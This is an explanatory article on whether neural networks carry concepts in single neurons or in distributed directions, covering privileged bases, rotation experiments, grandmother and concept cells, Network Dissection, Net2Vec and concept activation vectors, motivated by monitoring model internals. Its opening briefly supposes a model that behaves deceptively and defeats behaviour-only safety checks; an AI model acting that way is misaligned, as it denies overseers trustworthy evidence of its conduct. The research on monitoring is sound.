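# Single neurons or distributed directions: where neural networks carry concepts, and what this means for monitoring them

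## Neurons, directions and bases in a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Researchers pursue it partly for safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures that work only on a model's behaviour are not robust to a model that behaves deceptively. Researchers would therefore like to monitor the model's internals as well, but to do that they have to know where to look. A large language model produces millions of numbers while it processes a single sentence, and if it has any internal trace of a concept such as "deception", that trace must be in some of those numbers, alone or in combination.

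The two main candidates for what holds a concept in a neural network are a single neuron and a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. The choice between them affects what a monitor measures and what it is likely to miss. In this debate, a concept is something a person can name and recognise in inputs or behaviour. A feature is a neuron or direction that someone has found inside a model, and it may or may not match a concept.

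### Activations as vectors

A neural network computes in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple function called a nonlinearity. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The resulting list is the layer's activation vector, h = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ), which is a point in n-dimensional space for each input to the network.

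A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of this vector. In image networks, the layer computes the same quantity at every position in the picture, and a unit is the whole channel of these values.

A direction is a list of n weights, w, which researchers usually scale so that their squares add up to one. An activation's score on the direction is the dot product w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Researchers disagree about whether the directions that match concepts tend to be single neurons.

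Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose values can be negative or positive. If the first neuron alone carries the concept "dog", a picture containing a dog at strength 5 produces the activation (5, 0), and anyone who wants to detect dogs can watch only that neuron. If "dog" instead lies along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the same picture produces (4, 3). Its score on that direction is still 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, but neither neuron shows the full strength.

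A second concept, "car", might lie along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8). A car at strength 5 then produces (−3, 4), which scores exactly 0 on the dog direction, so the two directions separate dogs from cars perfectly. But neuron two has a value of 3 for the dog and 4 for the car, so a dog detector that read only this neuron would respond more strongly to the car. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, as this one does, and monosemantic if it responds to just one. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but under a hypothesis known as superposition, a layer may hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap and the features are rarely active together.

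### Rotating the axes

The two versions of the dog example differ only by a rotation. The first new coordinate is 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ and the second is −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. The dog's activation (4, 3) becomes (5, 0) and the car's (−3, 4) becomes (0, 5), so each concept has its own coordinate. If the next layer computed a dog score with the weights (0.8, 0.6) before the rotation, it needs the weights (1, 0) afterwards to produce the same score, which is 5 for the dog's activation.

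We can rotate the hidden coordinates of a network of any size without changing its output, as long as the network has no nonlinearity. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, write a two-layer linear network as f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the two layers' weight matrices. Inserting any rotation O after the first layer and its inverse before the second gives W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which is the same function. Whether a single neuron represents "dog" in such a network therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

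In real networks, the choice of axes can affect how many concepts turn up. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated the 256 channels of one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. The rotated coordinates matched 80% fewer distinct visual concepts than the original channels. Measuring the network's accuracy would not have revealed this difference, because a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the original outputs.

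A likely reason is the nonlinearity. Suppose the two-neuron layer applies a ReLU to the weighted sums (−3, 4), giving (0, 4). If we instead rotate the sums to (0, 5) first, the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (−3, 4). The later layers receive a different input because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the axes. A set of axes is called a basis, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its axes special in this way. They reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis. They also warn that a privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

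Two experiments test how much the axes matter. Brown and colleagues took a small image classifier, applied a random rotation just before a layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. They repeated this layer by layer. Even after retraining, the loss of accuracy was about as bad as if the frozen layers had never been trained. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the cause more directly. He built small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, with nonlinearities that act along axes other than the neurons'. After training, the activations clustered around the new axes and not around the neurons'. This is good causal evidence that the nonlinearity sets the preferred axes, if only in small networks. Clustering around an axis is still a weaker finding than showing that the axis matches something a person could name.

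### Where a transformer has neurons

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of similar blocks. In each block, an attention part moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the stream after block i as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, where a is the attention output and m is the MLP output.

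The neurons are inside the MLP layer. The layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinearity to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to the stream's width. The neuron activations are the values between the nonlinearity and the down-projection. Models the size of the smallest GPT-2, such as those trained in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), have a stream 768 numbers wide and 12 blocks with 3,072 neurons each, for a total of 36,864 neurons. Many newer models, including Meta's Llama family, use a gated variant that computes two long lists, applies the nonlinearity to one, and multiplies the two together entry by entry. In these models, the neurons are the products. Every step between the matrices still acts on one coordinate at a time, so the basis remains privileged. No such step privileges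 the basis of the MLP's output after the down-projection, and the output's coordinates are not neurons in this sense, although some earlier comparisons used them as neurons.

The residual stream has no coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinearity. As Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, every part of the model that reads from the stream or adds to it does so through a matrix. One can therefore rotate the stream by Q and fold the reverse rotation into each matrix W that comes next, since (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. The same Q must be used along the whole stream, as *ConQuR* (2026) explains, because each block adds to the output of earlier blocks. The common form of the normalisation step before each part of a block doesn't prevent this. It divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change, and then rescales each coordinate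 by a fixed factor, which one can move into the next matrix before rotating the stream.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) uses this freedom to rotate the residual stream of Llama-2 models, which spreads out extreme values so that each number can be stored in four bits. The rotation by itself doesn't change the model's output and adds no computation at run time. Rotating the neuron activations inside the MLP does require an extra operation at run time, because the nonlinearity prevents the rotation from being merged into the weight matrix before it.

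So in theory no coordinate of the residual stream should stand out, but in practice some do. In a model of 200 million parameters, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. When they rotated a version of the model with a simplified normalisation, its loss barely changed, which suggested that the cause was training rather than the architecture. They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the existing axes as special. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained one 12-million-parameter model twice and compared the excess kurtosis of its activations, a measure of extreme values that is near zero when no axis is special. It passed 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with plain gradient descent.

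Adam does not seem to be the only cause of oversized coordinates at larger scale. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56 in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with Adam and 361 in one trained with another algorithm, Muon. Only Muon together with two changes to the architecture brought the figure down to 0.04. So the claim that the residual stream has no privileged basis is only a first approximation. But a few oversized coordinates do not mean that each coordinate carries one concept, and researchers who study the stream generally look for directions.

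### Probes, ablation and steering

A linear probe is a direction fitted to labelled examples to detect one concept. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term "linear classifier probe". Given enough activations from the two-neuron layer, labelled "dog" or "no dog", a probe should end up close to (0.8, 0.6). It classifies an activation as "dog" when the activation's projection onto that direction is above a threshold.

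Ablation means removing a unit's contribution and seeing how behaviour changes. To ablate a direction w, we subtract the component of the activation h along it, which leaves h − (w·h)w. Mean ablation is a gentler version that replaces the unit's value with its average over a dataset. Ablating a direction can have a different effect from ablating a neuron. Ablating the dog direction changes the dog's activation from (4, 3) to (0, 0) and leaves the car's at (−3, 4). Ablating neuron one changes the dog's activation to (0, 3), which still scores 1.8 on the dog direction, and the car's to (0, 4), which scores 2.4 on that direction, up from 0.

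Steering means setting a unit's activation by hand, or adding a multiple of a direction to the activation vector, to see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. Adding (4, 3) to the activation vector for an empty street should make the network report a dog.

### Five questions behind the word "carries"

The claim that a unit carries a concept can mean several things, and a unit may fit some of those meanings well and others badly.

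A unit is selective for a concept if it responds only to that concept, and sensitive if it responds to every instance of it. Bau and colleagues measured both with a single score. They divided the image area where a unit was strongly active and the concept was present by the area where at least one of the two held. A unit that is active on a tenth of all dog pixels and on nothing else scores 0.1. So does a unit that is active on every dog pixel and on nine times as many other pixels. The score doesn't distinguish these two failures, which matters for monitoring because the first unit would miss most cases and the second would raise many false alarms.

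A successful probe does not show whether a neuron or direction has a causal effect, that is, whether changing it would change the network's behaviour. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes an experiment in which probes recovered a property from the activations well above chance, even though the property was random noise with respect to the network's task and the network had no use for it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other limits of the method. A probe can still be a usable detector of something the network does not use, but it then relies on a correlation that may not hold when the inputs change.

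The evidence is mixed on whether neurons are reproducible, meaning that a different method or a new training run would find the same unit again. Brown and colleagues matched neurons across separately trained image networks as closely as they could. At every width except the smallest, these matched neurons correlated less than neurons matched across untrained networks. However, *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that neurons from different runs of the same network match each other significantly better than randomly rotated axes do. These findings are compatible. Neuron axes recur more than chance would predict, but two runs fall well short of producing the same set.

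In the residual stream, the axes hardly recur from one model to another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine small language models that differed only in their random starting point. He used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. A dictionary learned on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant guess. After he fitted a single rotation between the two models, the dictionary worked almost as well as one trained on the second model. Oskin also found that two models from different seeds represented concepts in coordinate frames about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated ones. All of these models are tiny by current standards. If the pattern holds in large ones, a residual-stream direction that detects deception in one model will be useless in a separately trained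 copy until someone finds the rotation between them.

The last question, completeness, is whether the whole set of units accounts for what the layer does or only for the parts that someone thought to look for. Arora and colleagues test a narrower version of this, one task at a time. They keep a chosen set of units, mean-ablate all the others, and measure how much of the model's performance on the task remains. Then they mean-ablate only the chosen set and measure again. With a perfect set, performance is fully preserved in the first test and entirely lost in the second. Their main task is subject-verb agreement, and a set of units can pass both tests on it while leaving most of the layer's other work unexplained.

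## Local and distributed codes before deep learning

Most of these questions are older than deep learning. From the 1960s on, neuroscientists argued about whether the brain represents a familiar object with dedicated cells (a local code) or with a pattern of activity across many shared cells (a distributed code). In the 1980s, researchers who built small artificial networks worked out what each code can represent and where it fails.

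### Gnostic units, grandmother cells and cardinal cells

By the mid-1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly specific patterns. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that this hierarchy continues up to "gnostic" neurons, each of which responds to one complex thing, such as a face, a hand or a place. As Gross (2002) recounts in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, Konorski grouped these neurons into a field for each category. He predicted that damage to a field would destroy the ability to recognise its category, which fitted what he knew of patients who could no longer recognise faces after a brain injury.

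The better-known name, "grandmother cell", comes from a humorous story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells in a patient's brain that respond only to the patient's mother, however she is shown, and removes them. The patient then remembers the meals she cooked but not who cooked them, although he still understands what a mother is in general. The surgeon goes on to study grandmother cells. The hypothesis is about what each cell responds to. As in the story, many cells can have the same response, so losing one or two need not erase the concept.

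Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, rejected grandmother cells in 1972 but still considered single neurons central. The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces the five "dogmas" of his neuron doctrine. Two of them are that the sensory system represents its input as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible, and that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each matching a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for. Barlow thought that one cell could not capture every aspect of a percept. According to Gross, Barlow called his neurons "cardinal" cells because cardinals are more numerous than popes, alluding to the single "pontifical" cell that William James had imagined in 1890. On Barlow's view, we could interpret each neuron on its own but would need several to identify what a person is seeing.

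The first good candidates were cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex. In the early 1970s Gross and colleagues reported that some of them fired selectively to hands or faces, and Konorski took this as confirmation. But even the most selective face cells usually respond, if more weakly, to a variety of faces, so a single cell can detect faces in general well but identify a particular face poorly. Face cells also differ in which aspects of a face affect them. Gross therefore suggests that a specialised group of face cells represents each particular face.

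### How many items ten units can hold

Suppose we have ten units, each either on or off. If every item has its own unit, the units can represent 10 items. If every item turns on two units, they can represent 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 items, one for each possible pair. If any pattern of on and off can stand for an item, they can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 items.

Sharing units between items causes interference when several items are present at once. Suppose a unit is on whenever at least one of the items present uses it. With one unit per item, any number of items can be present without confusion. In the two-unit code, write {1,2} for the item that uses units 1 and 2. Then {1,2} and {3,4} together turn on units 1 to 4, but so do {1,3} and {2,4}, and {1,4} and {2,3}, so we can't tell which pair is present. In the fully distributed code, two items together always produce a pattern that already stands for some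 single item, so we can't even tell how many items are present.

The ten units have 1,024 possible states under every code. The local code can represent any combination of 10 items, while the fully distributed code can represent only one item at a time, but out of 1,024. Which is better depends on how many items are usually present at once, and later work on superposition describes this trade-off geometrically.

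### The 1986 case for distributed representation

Connectionism studies thinking using networks of simple, neuron-like units. Its best-known early work is *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection edited by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986). One chapter, *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), argues that distributed codes use units more efficiently than local ones. An on/off unit conveys the most information, one bit, if it is on half the time. A unit that is on 1% of the time conveys about 0.08 bits, so giving a rare item its own unit wastes most of the unit's capacity.

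Their main example is the problem of locating a dot in space. Each unit covers a round zone and is on if the dot is inside it. As the dot moves along a line, the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and larger zones put more edges in its path. In a space with k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times more accurate. Larger zones make each active unit less specific but the combination more specific. The method fails if too many dots are present at once. As a rule of thumb, the zones should be about as wide as the distance between the dots.

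Distributed codes also generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections from the units that are active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" shares many of those units, the network will also predict that gorillas like onions. When the items are unrelated, this spillover is an error, which Hinton and colleagues call interference. Perpendicular patterns would prevent both the interference and the useful generalisation.

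Shared units can be almost free of false alarms, but only if the features are rare. In one of the chapter's models, a written word turns on u intermediate units. Each unit responds to a set of w words and supports every feature of meaning that any of those words has. A feature turns on only if all u active units support it. If a proportion p of words have the feature, the probability that it turns on by mistake is f = [1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ. With ten active units and 20 words per unit, this is about 1 in 40 million for a feature that 1% of words have, and about 23% for a feature that 10% of words have.

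The chapter also reports a small trained network that linked 20 words to their meanings through 20 intermediate units and was right 99.9% of the time. A code with one unit per word would also have needed 20 units, so the simulation doesn't show that distributed codes need fewer. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words and didn't erase any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were the exact meaning of a different word. Ablating a single unit in a network like this would not reveal a concept that belongs to that unit, because each unit contributes to several words.

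A code can also give every item its own pattern and still not let a unit in the next layer sort the items correctly. Hinton and colleagues imagine a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. With one unit for each letter in each position, all four strings have different patterns, but a unit that adds up weighted inputs can't separate the words from the non-words. Between them, "wig" and "leg" contain the same letters in the same positions as "weg" and "lig", so the two pairs always have the same total score. The words therefore can't both score above a threshold while the non-words both score below it. Adding one unit for the combination "wi" and another for "le" solves the problem. These units are less general than letter units, but each can still be used for many words in a larger vocabulary.

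In his chapter in the second volume, Paul Smolensky treats moving from a description in terms of units to one in terms of patterns as a change of coordinates. The two descriptions are equivalent only if the network is linear. Smolensky later developed a way to record which item fills which role, for example that the chimpanzee does the liking and the onion is what it likes. Each unit in his scheme multiplies one feature of the role by one feature of the item.

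### Human cells that respond to one famous person

Evidence for very selective cells in people came from patients with epilepsy. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The researchers recorded from the hippocampus and nearby areas of the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in long-term memory. In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had produced a response, mixed with other pictures. They showed each picture six times, for one second each time.

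The researchers recorded 343 single cells and 650 "multi-units", each the combined signal of several cells. Of these 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. The researchers then tested whether a unit's responses separated the views of one person or thing from all other pictures better than they separated 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures from the rest. Fifty-one units passed, of which 21 were multi-units.

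One patient had a cell that responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and very weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. In all, eight units responded selectively to both a person or object and its name, which visual similarity could not explain. One multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a later review, adds that researchers could tell from such cells which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture of that person.

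Quian Quiroga and colleagues called the code sparse, because few cells respond to any one picture, and explicit, because a very small number of cells is enough to identify the person. They did not conclude that the brain has one cell per person. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things, and the sessions, which lasted about half an hour, could test only a tiny part of what a patient can recognise. The researchers also reasoned that if each cell responded to just one thing, they would have been very unlikely to find a picture that drove it in so short a time, using only about a hundred pictures.

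In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) applied this reasoning to the responses of 1,425 units in 34 sessions. They used Bayes' rule to estimate what fraction of the things a person knows would activate a typical cell. With the same strict definition of a response as in 2005, the average estimate was 0.54%. If an adult can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. If the region has about a billion neurons, each object activates about five million.

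Such a cell can easily seem to respond to only one person. If a cell responds to 0.5% of all objects, the chance that it responds to none of 99 unrelated pictures is 0.995⁹⁹, or about 61%. However, the figure of 50 to 150 depends on the assumption that these cells belong to a system for recognising objects. Waydo and colleagues point out that the cells might instead track what a person has seen recently. In that case there might be only hundreds of things to track, and each cell might respond to one or a few of them.

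### Mixed selectivity

Other cells are much harder to label. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember which two pictures they had seen and in what order. Many neurons responded to combinations of the pictures and the type of memory test. Their response to a combination often differed from the sum of their responses to its parts, which the researchers call nonlinear mixed selectivity.

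Such a neuron looks like noise to someone trying to name it, but it does the same job as the "wi" unit in the tiny language. Suppose x and y are two facts about a task, each 0 or 1, and the animal should act only if exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of x and y separates the cases where it should act from those where it shouldn't. If a third neuron has the value xy, the sum x + y − 2xy is 1 exactly when the animal should act. Rigotti and colleagues found that the neural activity varied along fewer independent dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the animals needed these mixed responses to do the task. This result is a correlation, though, and it comes from a different brain area and a different kind of task than the recordings of Jennifer Aniston cells, so it is compatible with the selective cells found there.

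### What more recordings could settle

The main obstacle to measuring how many things activate a given cell was limited sampling of both cells and pictures. An electrode in the hippocampus may have well over a hundred neurons within range, but researchers typically identify one to five of them, since most stay silent throughout a session. Testing more pictures can show that a cell is less selective than it seemed, but no finite set can prove that it responds to only one thing.

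The dispute is also partly about definitions. For Gross, a grandmother cell responds only to one specific thing. Jeffrey Bowers, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, requires that a unit code for one familiar thing and not directly contribute to representing anything else. Under his definition, a cell might respond weakly to other things and still qualify, as long as those responses don't directly contribute to representing them. It is also unclear what counts as one thing. The Jennifer Aniston cell responded the next day to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*. We can call it an imperfect detector of Aniston or a good detector of actresses from *Friends*, and the recordings alone are not enough to choose between these labels.

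A commentary on Barwich's *The Value of Failure in Science* argues purely by definition that concept cells, as researchers came to call the cells from the 2005 study, are simply grandmother cells. It defines a population code as one in which no single cell has a meaning of its own, whereas each concept cell does have one. But Barlow's cardinal cells would each have a meaning and still work as a group, so this definition rules out his position without testing it.

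*Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) argues that these cells play no causal role in recognition, partly because there are no reported cases of patients who lost the ability to recognise one highly familiar object but could still recognise everything else. The lack of such cases is weak evidence if millions of cells respond to each object and each cell responds to many objects, because no natural injury would remove exactly the cells that respond to one object, the way the surgeon does in Lettvin's story.

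In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron on as many inputs as their computing resources allow, and ablate any neurons they choose. They have since found artificial neurons that, like the Halle Berry cell, respond to both pictures of a person and that person's written name. Such extensive recording removes much of the sampling problem, but researchers still have to decide what counts as one concept and how much response to other things to tolerate.

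## Image networks, 2013 to 2021

In the early 2010s, researchers usually found out what a unit in an image classifier responded to by running thousands of pictures through the network and looking for something in common among the few that activated the unit most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did the same for randomly chosen directions, using held-out pictures, in AlexNet and in a network that read handwritten digits. In both networks, the top pictures for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top pictures for a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that high-level units could not be distinguished from random combinations of units.

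If that was right, a unit that seemed to detect dogs was no more special than any other direction in the layer. But Szegedy and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and had no score for how well a unit or direction matched a concept. If pictures of similar things produce similar activations, the pictures that activate most strongly along almost any direction will tend to look alike. The researchers also could not tell from a handful of top pictures how often a unit failed to respond to other pictures of the same thing.

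### Network Dissection

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, replaced this visual judgement with a score. The method needs pictures in which someone has marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged several labelled datasets into one, called Broden, with more than 60,000 pictures and 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. A black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "black", "cat" and "leg".

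They ran every picture through the network and recorded each unit's activation at every position. For each unit k, they set a threshold Tₖ that the activation exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions. A unit's map of activations is much coarser than the picture, so they enlarged it to the picture's size and marked every pixel where it reached the threshold. This gave a mask Mₖ(x) for each picture x, which they compared with the mask L꜀(x) of pixels labelled with concept c. The unit's score for the concept is the overlap ratio described earlier, known as intersection over union, or IoU:

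IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

Here |·| is the number of pixels in a mask, and the sums run over all pictures with labels in the same category as c. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and labelled it with the concept that gave this score. They then counted the concepts with at least one detector in the layer, and called this the number of unique detectors. Ten dog units would add only one to this count.

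A score of 0.04 is low. If the unit's mask and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough to reach it. The score is still far above chance, since two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5% of all pixels would score about 0.0025. A unit at the cut-off is therefore clearly associated with its concept but may miss more than 90% of the concept's pixels. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

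The fixed activation threshold also limits the score for common concepts. Each pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour labels, so a colour covers about 9% of pixels on average. A unit whose mask covers 0.5% of pixels can score at most 0.5/9, or about 0.055, on a colour of average frequency, even if every pixel in the mask has the right colour.

A unit with a low score can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a unit that scored only 0.09 for "airplane". Its network had been trained to classify scenes, with no airplane labels. When they classified new pictures by whether the unit's peak activation passed a fixed value, they separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

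In the 2017 work, Bau and colleagues also compared their automatic labels with human judgement. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. For these units, a second group of raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, where units respond to simple patterns that are mostly not labelled in Broden, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones.

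### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues tested the 2013 claim by counting unique detectors. If concepts turn up in most directions, rotating a layer's axes should change which concepts the coordinates match but not how many. If training instead aligns concepts with units, rotation should reduce the number.

They took conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. It has 256 units, so its activations at each position form a 256-dimensional vector. They applied a random rotation to these vectors and scored each coordinate of the result as if it were a unit. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and by less when they rotated the axes only part of the way. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects.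 The number fell substantially in both.

A network still gives its original outputs if it first undoes the rotation. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn to use the rotated activations without undoing the rotation. They froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues described earlier, rotation did lasting damage because it came just before a nonlinearity. Zhou and colleagues applied the rotation after the nonlinearity, so the next layer only had to learn rotated weights.

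Zhou and colleagues also found a probable reason for the 2013 result. For some concepts, such as heads, the pictures that most strongly activated a rotated coordinate looked very consistent, but the coordinate's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Someone who looked only at the top pictures would have missed the difference.

The rotation test refutes the idea that all directions are equally meaningful. It doesn't show that the units are the best directions, because Bau and colleagues compared them only with random directions, not with directions chosen to match a concept. In 256 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine of about 1/√256, or 0.06. Suppose "dog" lies along a direction that combines five units equally. Each of these units has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the dog direction, so the units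 would match dogs much better than random directions do, even though none of them is the dog direction.

### What affects the number of detectors

How well concepts align with units also depends on training. Batch normalisation, a common technique, rescales each unit's activations during training to a standard average and spread. When Bau and colleagues added it to AlexNet, accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the units became harder to interpret, with significantly fewer unique detectors. They guessed that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes while it learns.

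A version of AlexNet with 768 units in conv5 instead of 256 had many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy, but widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. The training task also affected which detectors formed. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input never contained colour.

The count also depends on the labels. A unit that matches a concept missing from Broden isn't counted as a detector of that concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, later found a unit in an image generator that consistently responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, but their automatic method had no label for it. Where labels overlap, the choice between them can be arbitrary. Network Dissection labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk", while people had written "horizontal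 lines". It also keeps only the best label for each unit, so its results don't distinguish a unit that passes the cut-off for two unrelated concepts from a unit that detects one.

### Fitting a combination to each concept

*Network Dissection* had compared single units only with random directions. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared the best single unit for each concept with a combination of units fitted to that concept. Fong and Vedaldi expected concepts to need combinations because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts in complex scenes.

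They set two tasks using Broden's labels. The first was to find the pixels that belong to a concept. They turned each unit's activation into an on/off signal with the same 0.5% threshold as before, then learned a weight for each signal. A pixel counts as part of the concept if the weighted sum is above zero. Giving one unit a weight of 1 and all others 0 gives the single-unit detector. The second task was to tell whether a picture contains the concept. They averaged each unit's activation over the picture and fitted a linear probe to the averages.

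In conv5 of an AlexNet trained on objects, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts on the first task and 88.1% on the second. A combination can always copy the best unit, so both figures should be 100% unless the fitting goes wrong. It often went wrong for lack of data. On the second task, the combination did worse for 133 concepts, of which 103 had at most 20 positive training pictures.

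The size of the improvement is better evidence. Fong and Vedaldi found that combining units improved performance by a factor of two to four in networks trained on labelled pictures, and by a factor of five to six in networks trained without labels, such as one that learned to match video frames with sound. Even in the first layer, combinations were up to four times as good as single units for some colours.

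Most concepts did not need the whole layer. When Fong and Vedaldi used only the units with the largest weights, performance on the first task peaked at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. On the second task, performance levelled off at about 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. The combinations also included many of the units that Network Dissection would have picked. For 82% of concepts in conv5, a unit's own IoU was significantly correlated with its weight in the combination, with negative weights counted as zero.

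A single unit could also miss many instances of its concept. For many pictures that contained a dog or a train, the best unit for that concept scored zero, often because its activation never passed the threshold anywhere in the picture. These misses don't show up in pixel totals over the whole dataset or in the pictures that activate the unit most. A monitor that relied on that unit would give no warning for the pictures it missed.

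Individual units also served several concepts. In the first layer, about 15% of units were each the best single unit for at least 20 concepts on the first task. One conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which could count as three concepts or as one, "torso of a farm animal".

Like other probes, the Net2Vec combinations may detect a concept even if the network doesn't use them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presented a method for testing whether a network's answer is sensitive to a fitted direction. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as striped things, and random pictures. A linear probe fitted to tell the two sets apart gives a direction v, the "concept activation vector". In some of the paper's experiments, 30 pictures of the concept from a search engine were enough.

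To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, Kim and colleagues measure how fast the network's zebra score rises as a layer's activation moves in the direction v of "striped". For each zebra picture, this rate is S = ∇h · v, where h is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations and ∇h is its gradient, which gives the score's rate of change with each coordinate. If the layer has two neurons, v is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient is (1, −0.5), then S is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The final result is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

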